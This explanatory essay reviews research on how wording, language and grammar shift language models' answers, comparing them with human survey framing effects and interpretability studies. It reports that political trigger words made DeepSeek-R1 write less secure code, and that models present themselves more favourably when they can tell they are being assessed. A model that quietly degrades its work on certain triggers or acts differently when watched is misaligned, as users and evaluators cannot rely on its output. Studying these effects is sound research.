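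The benchmark is more informative about differences between models. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max failed all ten prompts in both languages, while GPT-4o mini passed all ten in both. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance, although what counts as failing depends on Ko's criteria.

### Training text or a developer's restrictions

A model may avoid or slant a subject because its training text did, or because its developer made it do so. Since August 2023, China's rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited content that undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion.

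Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, looked for signs of these restrictions by asking nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The GPT and Llama models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Models also tended to refuse more in Chinese than in English, as expected if training text played a part, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.

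The gap could also reflect weaker technology or different customers. To check, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive topics that people can discuss fairly freely in China. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so they weren't simply bad at answering questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, refused the least. Both findings are consistent with deliberate restriction, though a comparison of nine models can't prove it.

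In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Overall, the language of the request affected the stance of the text more than the developer's country did, especially on issues concerning China. When the request was in Chinese, the share of texts that were entirely positive about such issues rose from 11 to 30% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6 to 22% for GPT-4o mini.

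The studies measured different behaviour, so they disagree less than they appear to. Pan and Xu counted refusals, which a developer can impose directly. Lim and Röttger measured the attitude expressed in the texts the models wrote, and the models rarely refused in their test. A developer's rules may determine whether a model discusses a banned subject, while its training texts influence how it describes the subjects it does discuss.

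American models provide the better evidence that training text influences the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favourable to Beijing in Chinese, yet their models changed in that direction in almost every comparison above. Ko's benchmark provides one of the clearest signs of restrictions. When he asked Qwen3 Max "Is Taiwan a country?", the service returned an error, which suggests that a filter stopped the question before the model could respond. Such a filter might well react to a single word, and a tester could mistake the result for a fact about how the model understands language.

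The two causes can also overlap. A company that wants its model to follow the official line can train it on text that does, instead of adding a separate filter. This may be why some Chinese models give much the same answers in both languages.

### Changing a place name in English

No published test appears to have varied only the place name or territorial phrase in an English question about territory. CrowdStrike ran the nearest experiment, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. It asked DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, to write computer code and added irrelevant details to the prompts. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

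According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws when the prompt was neutral, compared with 27.2% when the prompt asked for a program for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran the open version of the model, so an outside filter can't explain the increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports 30,250 tests, with 50 tasks run five times for each of 121 sets of trigger words, or 250 programs per set. If the neutral prompts also produced 250 programs, the 95% interval for the 8.2-point rise runs from about 1 to 16 points. About six of 121 comparisons would also look significant by chance, even if the trigger words had no effect. Several related terms had the same effect, which makes chance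 a less likely explanation.

Lawfare quotes CrowdStrike's suggestion that training in favour of the government may have taught the model to associate these words with something bad, and that this association carried over to the code. Nobody has tested that explanation. The experiment shows that a few English words can affect an unrelated answer, but those words added a politically loaded subject to the prompt, which is a much bigger change than replacing one ordinary phrase for a country with another.

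A closer test could replace "the Spratly Islands" with "the Nansha Islands", an English version of the Chinese name, and ask which country they belong to. The answer should stay the same because the islands are the same. If "Nansha" made models answer "China" more often, that would be direct evidence for the mechanism. Ko proposes a related cause that would also be easy to test. An international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and airline websites and business databases copy the entry. A model may have learned the association from millions of forms that were not written to make a political point.

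### What follows for "in China" and "on Chinese soil"

The studies of language and script make it plausible that "on Chinese soil" gets different answers from "in China", but they don't show that it does. Unlike simplified characters, neither phrase is clearly associated with one side of a dispute, so even the direction of an effect is hard to predict. Chinese state media might use "Chinese soil" to assert a claim to Taiwan, and an American newspaper might use it when reporting that an athlete won a medal in Beijing.

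An invented example shows how much smaller the effect of a phrase could be. Suppose a model has learned from two equally large bodies of text. In one, 80% of writers call Taiwan's status disputed, and in the other 40% do. If a change of language moved the model entirely from one to the other, its chance of calling the status disputed would change by 40 points. Now suppose that "on Chinese soil" is twice as common in the first body as in the second, while "in China" is equally common in both. By the formula at the start of this section, "in China" gives

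$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) = 0.60$$

and "on Chinese soil" gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) \approx 0.67.$$

The difference is only 7 points, and a tester would need several hundred runs of each wording to detect it reliably.

The effect should also depend on the question. The phrase "on Chinese soil" is unlikely to change a model's answer about whether giant pandas live in China, because texts that use the phrase agree with other texts on that point. Any effect is more likely for Taipei or the Spratly Islands, where sources conflict, or for the embassy in Beijing, because many people wrongly believe that an embassy is the territory of the country it represents. A researcher could estimate the size of the effect in advance by counting how often each phrase appears in an open collection such as CulturaX and checking what the surrounding text claims.

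## How people react to changes in wording

People who understand English perfectly well still change their answers when someone rewords a question. So a model that answers differently when "on Chinese soil" replaces "in China" may still have understood what the question meant. If a group of people showed the same 20-point drop as the model in the invented embassy example, the model's drop would be poor evidence that it lacks an ability people have.

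The strict account of parsing, on which an answer depends only on the question's meaning, therefore doesn't describe people very well either. A tester needs a human baseline that shows which changes affect people, in which direction and by how much. Opper's survey of 10,000 people supplied one for the car wash question, and survey researchers and psychologists have collected others since the 1940s.

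### Forbidden speeches and a deadly disease

In 1941, the survey researcher Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which interviewers asked two comparable groups of Americans the same question in different words. In one group, 62% said the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of the other group said it should "forbid" them. Forbidding something means not allowing it, so the two figures should have been about the same. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found gaps of more than 15 points, although by then far fewer people wanted to ban the speeches.

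Hippler and Schwarz (1986) explained the gap by the connotations of the two verbs. "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like encouragement, so people without a strong opinion tend to say no to both. These people understand the question, but they are reacting to what the words suggest beyond their literal meaning, much as a reader might react to "soil".

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) found a larger effect when they asked people to choose between two health programmes. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600, and described the programmes' results either as lives saved or as deaths.

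| Description | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | A one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, otherwise nobody: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | A one-third chance that nobody will die, otherwise all 600: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both rows describe the same two programmes. The expected number of survivors is 200 for each programme, since $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 600 = 200$. Yet the share of people who preferred the certain result fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to deaths.

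Researchers dispute whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. People can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Mandel (2014) reported that the effect disappeared when the options said "exactly", while Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) reported that it persisted despite such clarifications.

Later studies have replicated both effects. Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, found that the "forbid" effect was larger than in its original study and the disease effect was about half as large as in its original.

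### Moses and the ark

In the "forbid" and disease examples, people change their answers even though the meaning arguably stays the same. People also miss changes in wording that do alter the meaning. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answered "two", although it was Noah who took the animals. Of those who later showed that they knew about Noah, 81% had missed the wrong name. The participants read the question aloud, and the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain a mistake, so careless reading doesn't explain the result.

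The error depends on how similar the two people are. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Hebrew Bible with stories about water, but hardly anyone is fooled when the question names Nixon instead. Reder and Kusbit (1991) argued that people only roughly compare a question with what they remember, and accept it when the match is close enough. These readers can certainly parse the sentence, but they still rely on a form of pattern matching. The models that solved the original river-crossing puzzle when the user had asked only about the goat made a similar mistake.

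A few results suggest that models also miss a wrong word more easily when it is close to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* reports that an early ChatGPT detected unrelated wrong words more often than closely related ones. The models that Lehmann and colleagues tested resemble Erickson and Mattson's participants in another way, because they often had the information they needed and didn't use it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures for things like river lengths than some much larger models did, but were worse at picking the longer of two rivers. The Lehmann study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would make the same errors on the same questions.

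Like the car wash question, the Moses question is now too famous to be a good test of current models. A better test would put wrong but similar names into new questions, give the same questions to people, and count only cases where the person or model knows the right name.

### Survey biases in models

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine language models, including Llama 2 and OpenAI models, react to changes in survey questions as people do. They changed the questions in five ways that are known to bias people's answers, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid" and reversing the order of the options, and in three ways that don't normally affect people, such as adding typing errors.

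If a model responded to wording as people do, the first group of changes would shift its answers in the same direction as people's, and the second group would not shift them. None of the nine models showed this pattern consistently. Some changes shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's, and typing errors also shifted them significantly. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

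Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended the test to nine newer models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as trust, religion and democracy. Each model answered every version of every question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

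All nine models chose an answer option such as "very important" more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to over 2,000%, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B. Since an option's share of answers can't exceed 100%, Llama 3.1 8B must have chosen the option in fewer than 5% of its original answers.

The order of options also biases people. They tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, probably because the last options are freshest in memory. Rupprecht and colleagues expected the models to behave like readers but found that they behaved more like listeners. The cause is probably different, because a model can still access the whole list when it answers.

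Larger models also moved towards the centre of a scale when it included a middle option, as people tend to. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B did so on scales of every length, as did the smaller Mistral 7B, but the effect on other small models was mostly inconsistent or absent. Removing the "don't know" option leads some people to choose the middle instead, but it hardly changed the answers of the two largest models.

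Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms. Nearly every model's answers changed most when the question was paraphrased and the options were reversed at the same time. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, and the Llama results support this. Reversing the options left Llama 3.3 70B's distribution of answers exactly the same on 50% of the questions, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. But the figure for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 68%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 69%.

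This way of counting also favours models that always repeat themselves. Imagine a model that is evenly split between two options and completely unaffected by their order. Two sets of 25 answers from it would contain the same number of each option only

$$\frac{1}{2^{50}}\binom{50}{25} \approx 11\%$$

of the time. The study found that smaller models varied more between runs of the same prompt, so they would have scored lower even if the changes had had no effect. A second set of 25 answers to the original questions would have shown how much of the difference came from sampling variation.

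In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found similar biases outside surveys. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things were. The order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and a request for a justification all affected the answers, and the effects depended on one another. GPT-4 wasn't always better than GPT-3. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't remove the order bias or the label bias.

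### The same changes for people and models

Comparing models with "known" human biases relies on what other researchers found with other questions. Li, Papay and Klinger made a more direct comparison by giving people and five open models the same reworded instructions. The people rated how offensive a text was or chose the emotion it expressed. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, so nobody could notice the change and try to be consistent. Ten people judged each text under each version.

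The researchers measured how far the answers under each version differed from those under the original instructions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher figure for people doesn't mean they were more sensitive to wording, because they gave only ten answers per text while the models gave 100, and small groups of people differ from one another even when they have the same instructions. Just adding "or" before the last label produced a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, most of which must be variation of this kind.

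The divergence varied more from one change to another for models than for people, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people. Reversing the labels for offensiveness, for example, produced a divergence of 0.18 to 0.48 in models and 0.32 in people, which was no higher than people's average.

One change, replacing the names of the emotions with synonyms, strongly affected both people and models. The score for people rose to 0.44, and the models' scores were between 0.35 and 0.48. This is reasonable, since near-synonyms for an emotion seldom cover exactly the same cases.

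According to the abstract, typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models, but they did affect people. A more sensitive statistical test, which pooled all the texts, found significant changes in people's answers for 8 of the 18 combinations of task and rewording, when about one would be expected by chance. These included reversed labels in the offensiveness task and misspelled labels in the emotion task.

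By contrast, the sentence "Be careful with your answer" significantly changed which emotions people chose but hardly affected the models. A person who reads it may slow down and reconsider, but a model that immediately answers with a label has no obvious way to take more care. The result for people was only just significant, so it needs to be replicated.

Li, Papay and Klinger chose subjective tasks, on which reasonable people disagree. The differences could be smaller or larger for questions with a correct answer, such as whether an embassy in Beijing is on Chinese soil. All the models in this study and the two survey studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may react to wording more like people do, or their answers may just change less when the wording changes.

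### Rewording political statements

Questions about political opinions have no correct answers, so they are an obvious place to look for answers that depend on phrasing. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested models on the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They reworded only the question before each statement, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across ten such wordings, Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 statements (23%) and GPT-3.5 on 23 (37%).

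In one case, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The temperature was zero, so sampling variation doesn't explain the difference. Changing the wording also moved each model's overall position on the quiz's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. But both models always stayed in the same quarter, left-wing on economics and libertarian on social matters.

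The researchers ended every prompt by telling the model that it had to pick an option "or I will lose my job". Without this pressure, GPT-3.5 had given a usable answer to only one of the 62 statements, so most of its 23 contradictions are between opinions that it wouldn't otherwise have expressed. The explanation of the "forbid" effect suggests that people are also easily swayed by wording when they are forced to choose a side on a subject they have never considered.

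Two other studies from 2024 support the same conclusion. Ceron, Falk and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, used 239 policy statements from questionnaires that help European voters choose a party. They counted a model's opinion as reliable only if its answer stayed the same across repeated runs, paraphrases and a reversed order of labels, and reversed when the statement was negated. Reliability rose with size among models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The reliable opinions were not ideologically consistent, since the larger models favoured both a left-wing welfare state and right-wing policies on law and order. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) report in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* that Haller and colleagues paraphrased the Political Compass statements themselves and found that some paraphrases reversed the answer.

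Huang and colleagues separated different kinds of grammatical change. They rewrote Ceron and colleagues' statements in four ways that keep the meaning and, for comparison, two that reverse it. One rewrite that keeps the meaning changed "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate" to "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". Four models rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 to 7.

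The researchers counted an answer as a flip if the model changed sides when the meaning stayed the same, or stayed on the same side when the meaning was reversed. They counted flips only where the model clearly took a side on both versions. The ranges in the table cover the different kinds of rewrite.

| Model | Statements with a clear opinion | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Nearly all | 3.5–27.0% |
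| Gemma 3 12B | Slightly over half | 0–19.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54–68% | 0–23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40–56% | 0–14.3% |

The larger model in each family flipped less often. Some of this apparent improvement may come from its taking a clear side less often, since unclear answers couldn't count as flips.

Negated and opposite statements caused the most flips, so these small models were more prone to miss a change in meaning than to react to a change in grammar. Survey respondents can make the same error. When Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, roughly 60% agreed. In a comparable group, nearly as many agreed with the reverse statement. Some people evidently tend to agree with whichever statement they hear.

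Among the rewrites that kept the meaning, turning "request" into "make a request for" had the least effect. Sentences beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that …" had more. Part of that effect may be justified, because this construction suggests a contrast: organizers should be able to request the certificate and not something else. Someone who thinks they should also be able to ask for a test result might agree with the original and hesitate over the rewrite. (Huang and colleagues also traced where in the models these shifts arise.)

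*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found less sensitivity when models voted for or against real parliamentary motions. Smaller models occasionally changed their vote when the prompt was reworded, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable, although GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself on over a third of the Political Compass statements. The difference may be because a motion proposes something specific, which leaves less room for interpretation than a slogan about free markets. The studies also used different instructions and numbers of paraphrases, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5.

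*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrasing, answer format, label order and information about the user among the things that can still change a model's measured political position. Claims about a model's politics are safest when they describe broad tendencies that hold across many wordings.

### Models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, because thousands of simulated interviews cost far less than real ones. The models can reproduce average opinions on political subjects, but their answers often vary less than real people's. Whether the models can replace people depends on whether their answers are based on the content of the questions.

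In 2023, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, tested 43 models on questions from a large US government survey. The models' answers depended largely on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to choose options labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order to cancel such preferences, the answers were close to random.

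Random answers can look like the opinions of a particular group. If a question has four options, random choice gives each about 25%. The model will then seem to best represent whichever group's answers are spread most evenly. A researcher could easily report that the model "thinks like" that group, even though its answers hardly depend on the questions.

Later models answer less randomly, but a human-like bias can grow as models improve. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, from 2024, compared answers to a personality questionnaire with one question per prompt and with ten. With more questions per prompt, the models described themselves in more socially desirable terms, probably because they could more easily tell they were being assessed. All the models tested did this, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the effect was stronger in larger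 and newer ones. People also try to look good in surveys, but a model with a stronger bias than theirs would give misleading results.

Models that are less sensitive to wording aren't necessarily better substitutes for human respondents. In the study by Li, Papay and Klinger, rewording affected Llama 3.3 70B the least, but the distributions of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B were generally closer to people's. A perfectly logical model would read the questions well and give matching answers to "forbid" and "not allow", but it would poorly imitate the Americans in Rugg's survey, whose answers depended on which wording they were given.

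This matters most for the proposed use of models to test a questionnaire before it goes to real people, for example to find out whether "forbid" will produce different answers from "not allow", or whether the order of the options matters. People and models both react to new labels and to the order of options, and both can miss a change of meaning. But the direction and size of these effects differ too much for a model's reaction to predict a person's. A designer could first give the model pairs of questions whose effects on people are already known, preferably obscure ones it is unlikely to have memorised. If the model got the direction of those effects wrong, it would be of little use for testing a new questionnaire.

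## Evidence from inside the models

Two models can give the same answers by different methods. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. Early in training it got the practised sums right and failed on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. Much later it got nearly all of them right. The researchers examined its calculations and found that it now treated the numbers as rotations around a circle, a method that works for any sum. A tester who asked only the practised sums couldn't have told the early network from the late one.

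It is also hard to tell whether a model parses a question in ordinary language or matches it to a familiar pattern. Altered puzzles help because the two methods then lead to different answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model while it processes a question.

### Meaning that different wordings share

A model that parses sentences must somehow represent which words depend on which. Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for this information in ELMo and BERT, two early language models, with a simple tool called a structural probe. It works as follows:

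1. Take sentences for which linguists have drawn the grammatical links between words. In "The ambassador who met the generals resigned", a single link joins "ambassador" and "resigned", although four words separate them.
2. Count the links on the path between every pair of words.
3. Run the sentences through the model and record its list of numbers, $h_i$, for each word $i$.
4. Search for one matrix $B$, the same for all sentences, that makes distances between the lists match the number of links:

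$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

5. Use $B$ to predict the links in new sentences.

The probe recovered roughly 80% of the links from the larger version of BERT and roughly 60% from a network whose layers had random, untrained values. Most of the links were therefore predictable without any learned grammar, but training clearly helped. BERT had learned mainly by filling in missing words, without being taught grammar.

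However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. A model could represent every grammatical link in the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle and still recite the famous solution. To show that internal information affects the answer, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They first trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as smallness. They then gave the model a prompt, recorded which features were active, and traced how strongly each contributed to the others and to the answer. Finally, they changed some of the features in the original model to check that the changes had the effects the tracing predicted.

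Researchers prompted a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages and activated features for largeness. Other features, specific to each language, turned the result into "large", "grand" or "大". When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave a word for "cold".

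This is strong evidence for shared meaning because the three prompts have almost no text in common. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But sharing was only partial, so models could still describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Naming the opposite of "small" is also a very easy task, and the researchers reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

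The same kind of tracing could help explain the embassy example. If "on Chinese soil" activated features related to embassies as foreign territory and "in China" didn't, the popular misconception would become a much better explanation for a difference between the answers. Suppressing those features should then remove the difference.

### Sentence patterns linked to subjects

A model can also learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If a model has seen this pattern mostly in questions about countries, it might answer with a country whenever the pattern appears. It might even answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

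Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested for such links in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They looked only at the models' answers, but chose prompts that would distinguish several methods of reaching a right answer. The table shows how often a model using each method should still give the original answer after the prompt changes.

| Route to the original answer | Synonyms | Opposites or nonsense words, same pattern | A pattern from another subject |
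|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the question | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Remembering which names go together | Often | Often | Often |
| Remembering the exact prompt | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Linking certain words to a subject | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Linking a grammatical pattern to a subject | Often | Often | Rarely |

The main experiment used three open OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, further trained on 21,606 examples. The examples came from Wikipedia facts, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was deliberately vague. For instance, a place was "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

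The next table gives the percentage of prompts that got the original answer. In each pair, the first figure is for the pattern the model had learned for that kind of fact, and the second is for a pattern from another subject.

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93, 42 | 92, 51 | 94, 40 |
| Synonyms | 91, 40 | 91, 43 | 93, 42 |
| Opposites | 90, 41 | 90, 49 | 93, 56 |
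| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53, 44 | 75, 63 | 84, 50 |
| Random words | 24, 25 | 22, 27 | 13, 24 |

The models were undersensitive to changes in meaning, giving the trained answer about as often when words had the opposite meaning as when they had the same meaning. Restructuring the sentence lowered accuracy by 40 points for the smallest model but only 10 for the largest. Borrowing another subject's pattern lowered it by 41 to 54 points, even for the largest model.

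The results for nonsense are much weaker. In this experiment, models gave the correct answer 13 to 24% of the time when the nonsense followed the familiar pattern, although Zewe's MIT News article about the study said they "often" did so even for complete nonsense. They did slightly better when the nonsense followed an unfamiliar pattern, so the familiar pattern can't be the reason for those correct answers. The names alone may have been enough to suggest the answers.

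The vague wording also makes the drop for borrowed patterns hard to interpret. Paris has a fundamental association with France, but also with the Seine and with fashion. During training, the pattern was one of the few clues that the answer should be a country. Without that clue, a different answer would be reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to rely on a grammatical pattern, but not that they would do so when the words make the question clear, as in "Where is Paris located?"

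Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they hadn't trained, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For each tweet, they classed an instruction as belonging to the subject if the model answered correctly with it, and as coming from outside the subject if it didn't. They then replaced words in both groups of instructions with synonyms. With the reworded instructions, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 85% in the first group and 48% in the second. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 33% in both.

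Some of this gap comes from the method. A model will probably fail on a confusing instruction and fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, which would produce a gap between the two groups even if grammar had no effect. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative" because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They also didn't test any reasoning models.

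### Where a change of wording takes effect

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain mathematically why paraphrases get different answers. Let $h_0$ be the model's internal list of numbers at some layer for one wording, and $h_1$ the list for a paraphrase. The difference is $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The gradient, written $\nabla_h$, measures how quickly the log-probability of an answer $y$ rises or falls as each number in the list changes. For small differences,

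$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by the straight line that touches it. It implies a limit on how much the paraphrase can change the log-probability:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \; \|\Delta h\|$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector. A paraphrase that moves the internal numbers further can therefore have a larger effect, but it doesn't have to. Suppose there are only two internal numbers, the paraphrase changes them by 3 and 4, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The limit is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$, but the actual change is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 4 = 0$ because the numbers moved in a direction that doesn't affect this answer.

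The gradient also explains why wording matters most when a decision is close. If a paraphrase raises an answer's final score by a small amount $\delta$ without changing the other scores, the answer's log-probability rises by about $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is its probability. The same increase in score raises the log-probability 50 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$.

On this account, the risk from a paraphrase should grow with the distance $\|\Delta h\|$. Liu and Chu measured this distance in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In most cases, typing errors produced the largest distance, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This matches *Brittlebench*, where damaged words reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. Liu and Chu also found that reordering tokens produced a larger distance than slightly shifting their positions. Their main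 text and appendix are inconsistent about whether either change produced a larger distance than synonyms did.

Liu and Chu conclude that language models fail to group prompts with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The image classifier they used for comparison brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers.

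The comparison isn't fair, though. For the image classifier, all the lists were first scaled to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and it may have grown partly because all the internal numbers got larger. The prompts also differed in more than wording. Some ended with "Answer:" and others stopped right after the last option, where a bare letter is a less natural continuation. This may help explain why the template affected scores more than the question did in nine of the 11 models.

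To test whether $\Delta h$ causes the effect, Liu and Chu ran a model on the first wording, overwrote its internal numbers at one layer with those from the second wording, and let the remaining layers continue. They compared the result with an ordinary run of the second wording. For Qwen1.5 4B on science questions, the average difference in the log-probability of the right answer was 2.49 without overwriting. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote a layer a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 three-quarters of the way. In terms of probability, the typical gap shrank from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2.

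Much of this reduction was inevitable, because the researchers copied the numbers from the same run they compared the result with. The reduction confirms, as expected, that the effect of a wording passes through these numbers, but it does not explain why two sentences with the same meaning produced different numbers.

Huang and colleagues used the same technique, activation patching, to study the political statements they had rewritten in different grammatical forms. Before patching, they checked that the changes in opinion scores weren't just sampling variation. For Gemma 3 4B, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the score by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, while repeated runs of one prompt differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

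They then ran the original statement, saved the internal numbers at the end of the prompt, and copied them layer by layer into a run of the rewritten statement. To measure the result, they calculated how far one would have to move probability along the scale to turn one set of answers into another. If $D$ is this distance from the original answers, the share of the shift that a copy undoes is

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{after copying}}}{D_{\text{before copying}}}$$

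For example, suppose the answer is always 6 with the original wording, 4 with the rewrite, and 5 after copying. The distance then falls from 2 to 1, so $R$ is 0.5.

Copying a layer's full output undid the most of the shift, especially in the middle and later layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second part, which processes each token's numbers separately. Copying the output of only one part undid much less of the shift, and in the larger models it mostly moved the answer towards neutral.

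These results show where the original opinion can be restored, but the researchers acknowledge that the shift may begin elsewhere. By the later layers, the model's activations at the end of the prompt already contain much of what it has computed, so copying them also carries over the original answer.

Changes of opinion took effect in broadly similar layers whether the rewrite kept the meaning or reversed it. For the reversals, the researchers used only pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides. So the layers were similar whether the model was taking account of "not" or reacting to an irrelevant rearrangement. Finding where a change takes effect therefore isn't enough to tell parsing from pattern matching. To do that, researchers would have to identify what the numbers represent, as the Anthropic team tried to do.

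### Common and rare tasks

Knowing how a model was trained can also help predict its errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less. In a task with fixed rules, such as decoding a cipher, none of these factors changes how to find the correct answer. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

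| Common version | Correct | Rare version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse order | 32% |

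Some of the rare versions may be harder. A model receives tokens instead of letters, so it may have more trouble finding the second letter of a word than the first. The ciphers are a better comparison, since a shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than both a shift of 1 and a shift of 3. Sorting numbers is also a good control for sorting alphabetically. In web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, with 82% and 80% correct.

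GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence. With a shift of 13, which is common on internet forums, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. Its errors could be fluent. It once decoded a sentence saying that something was not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

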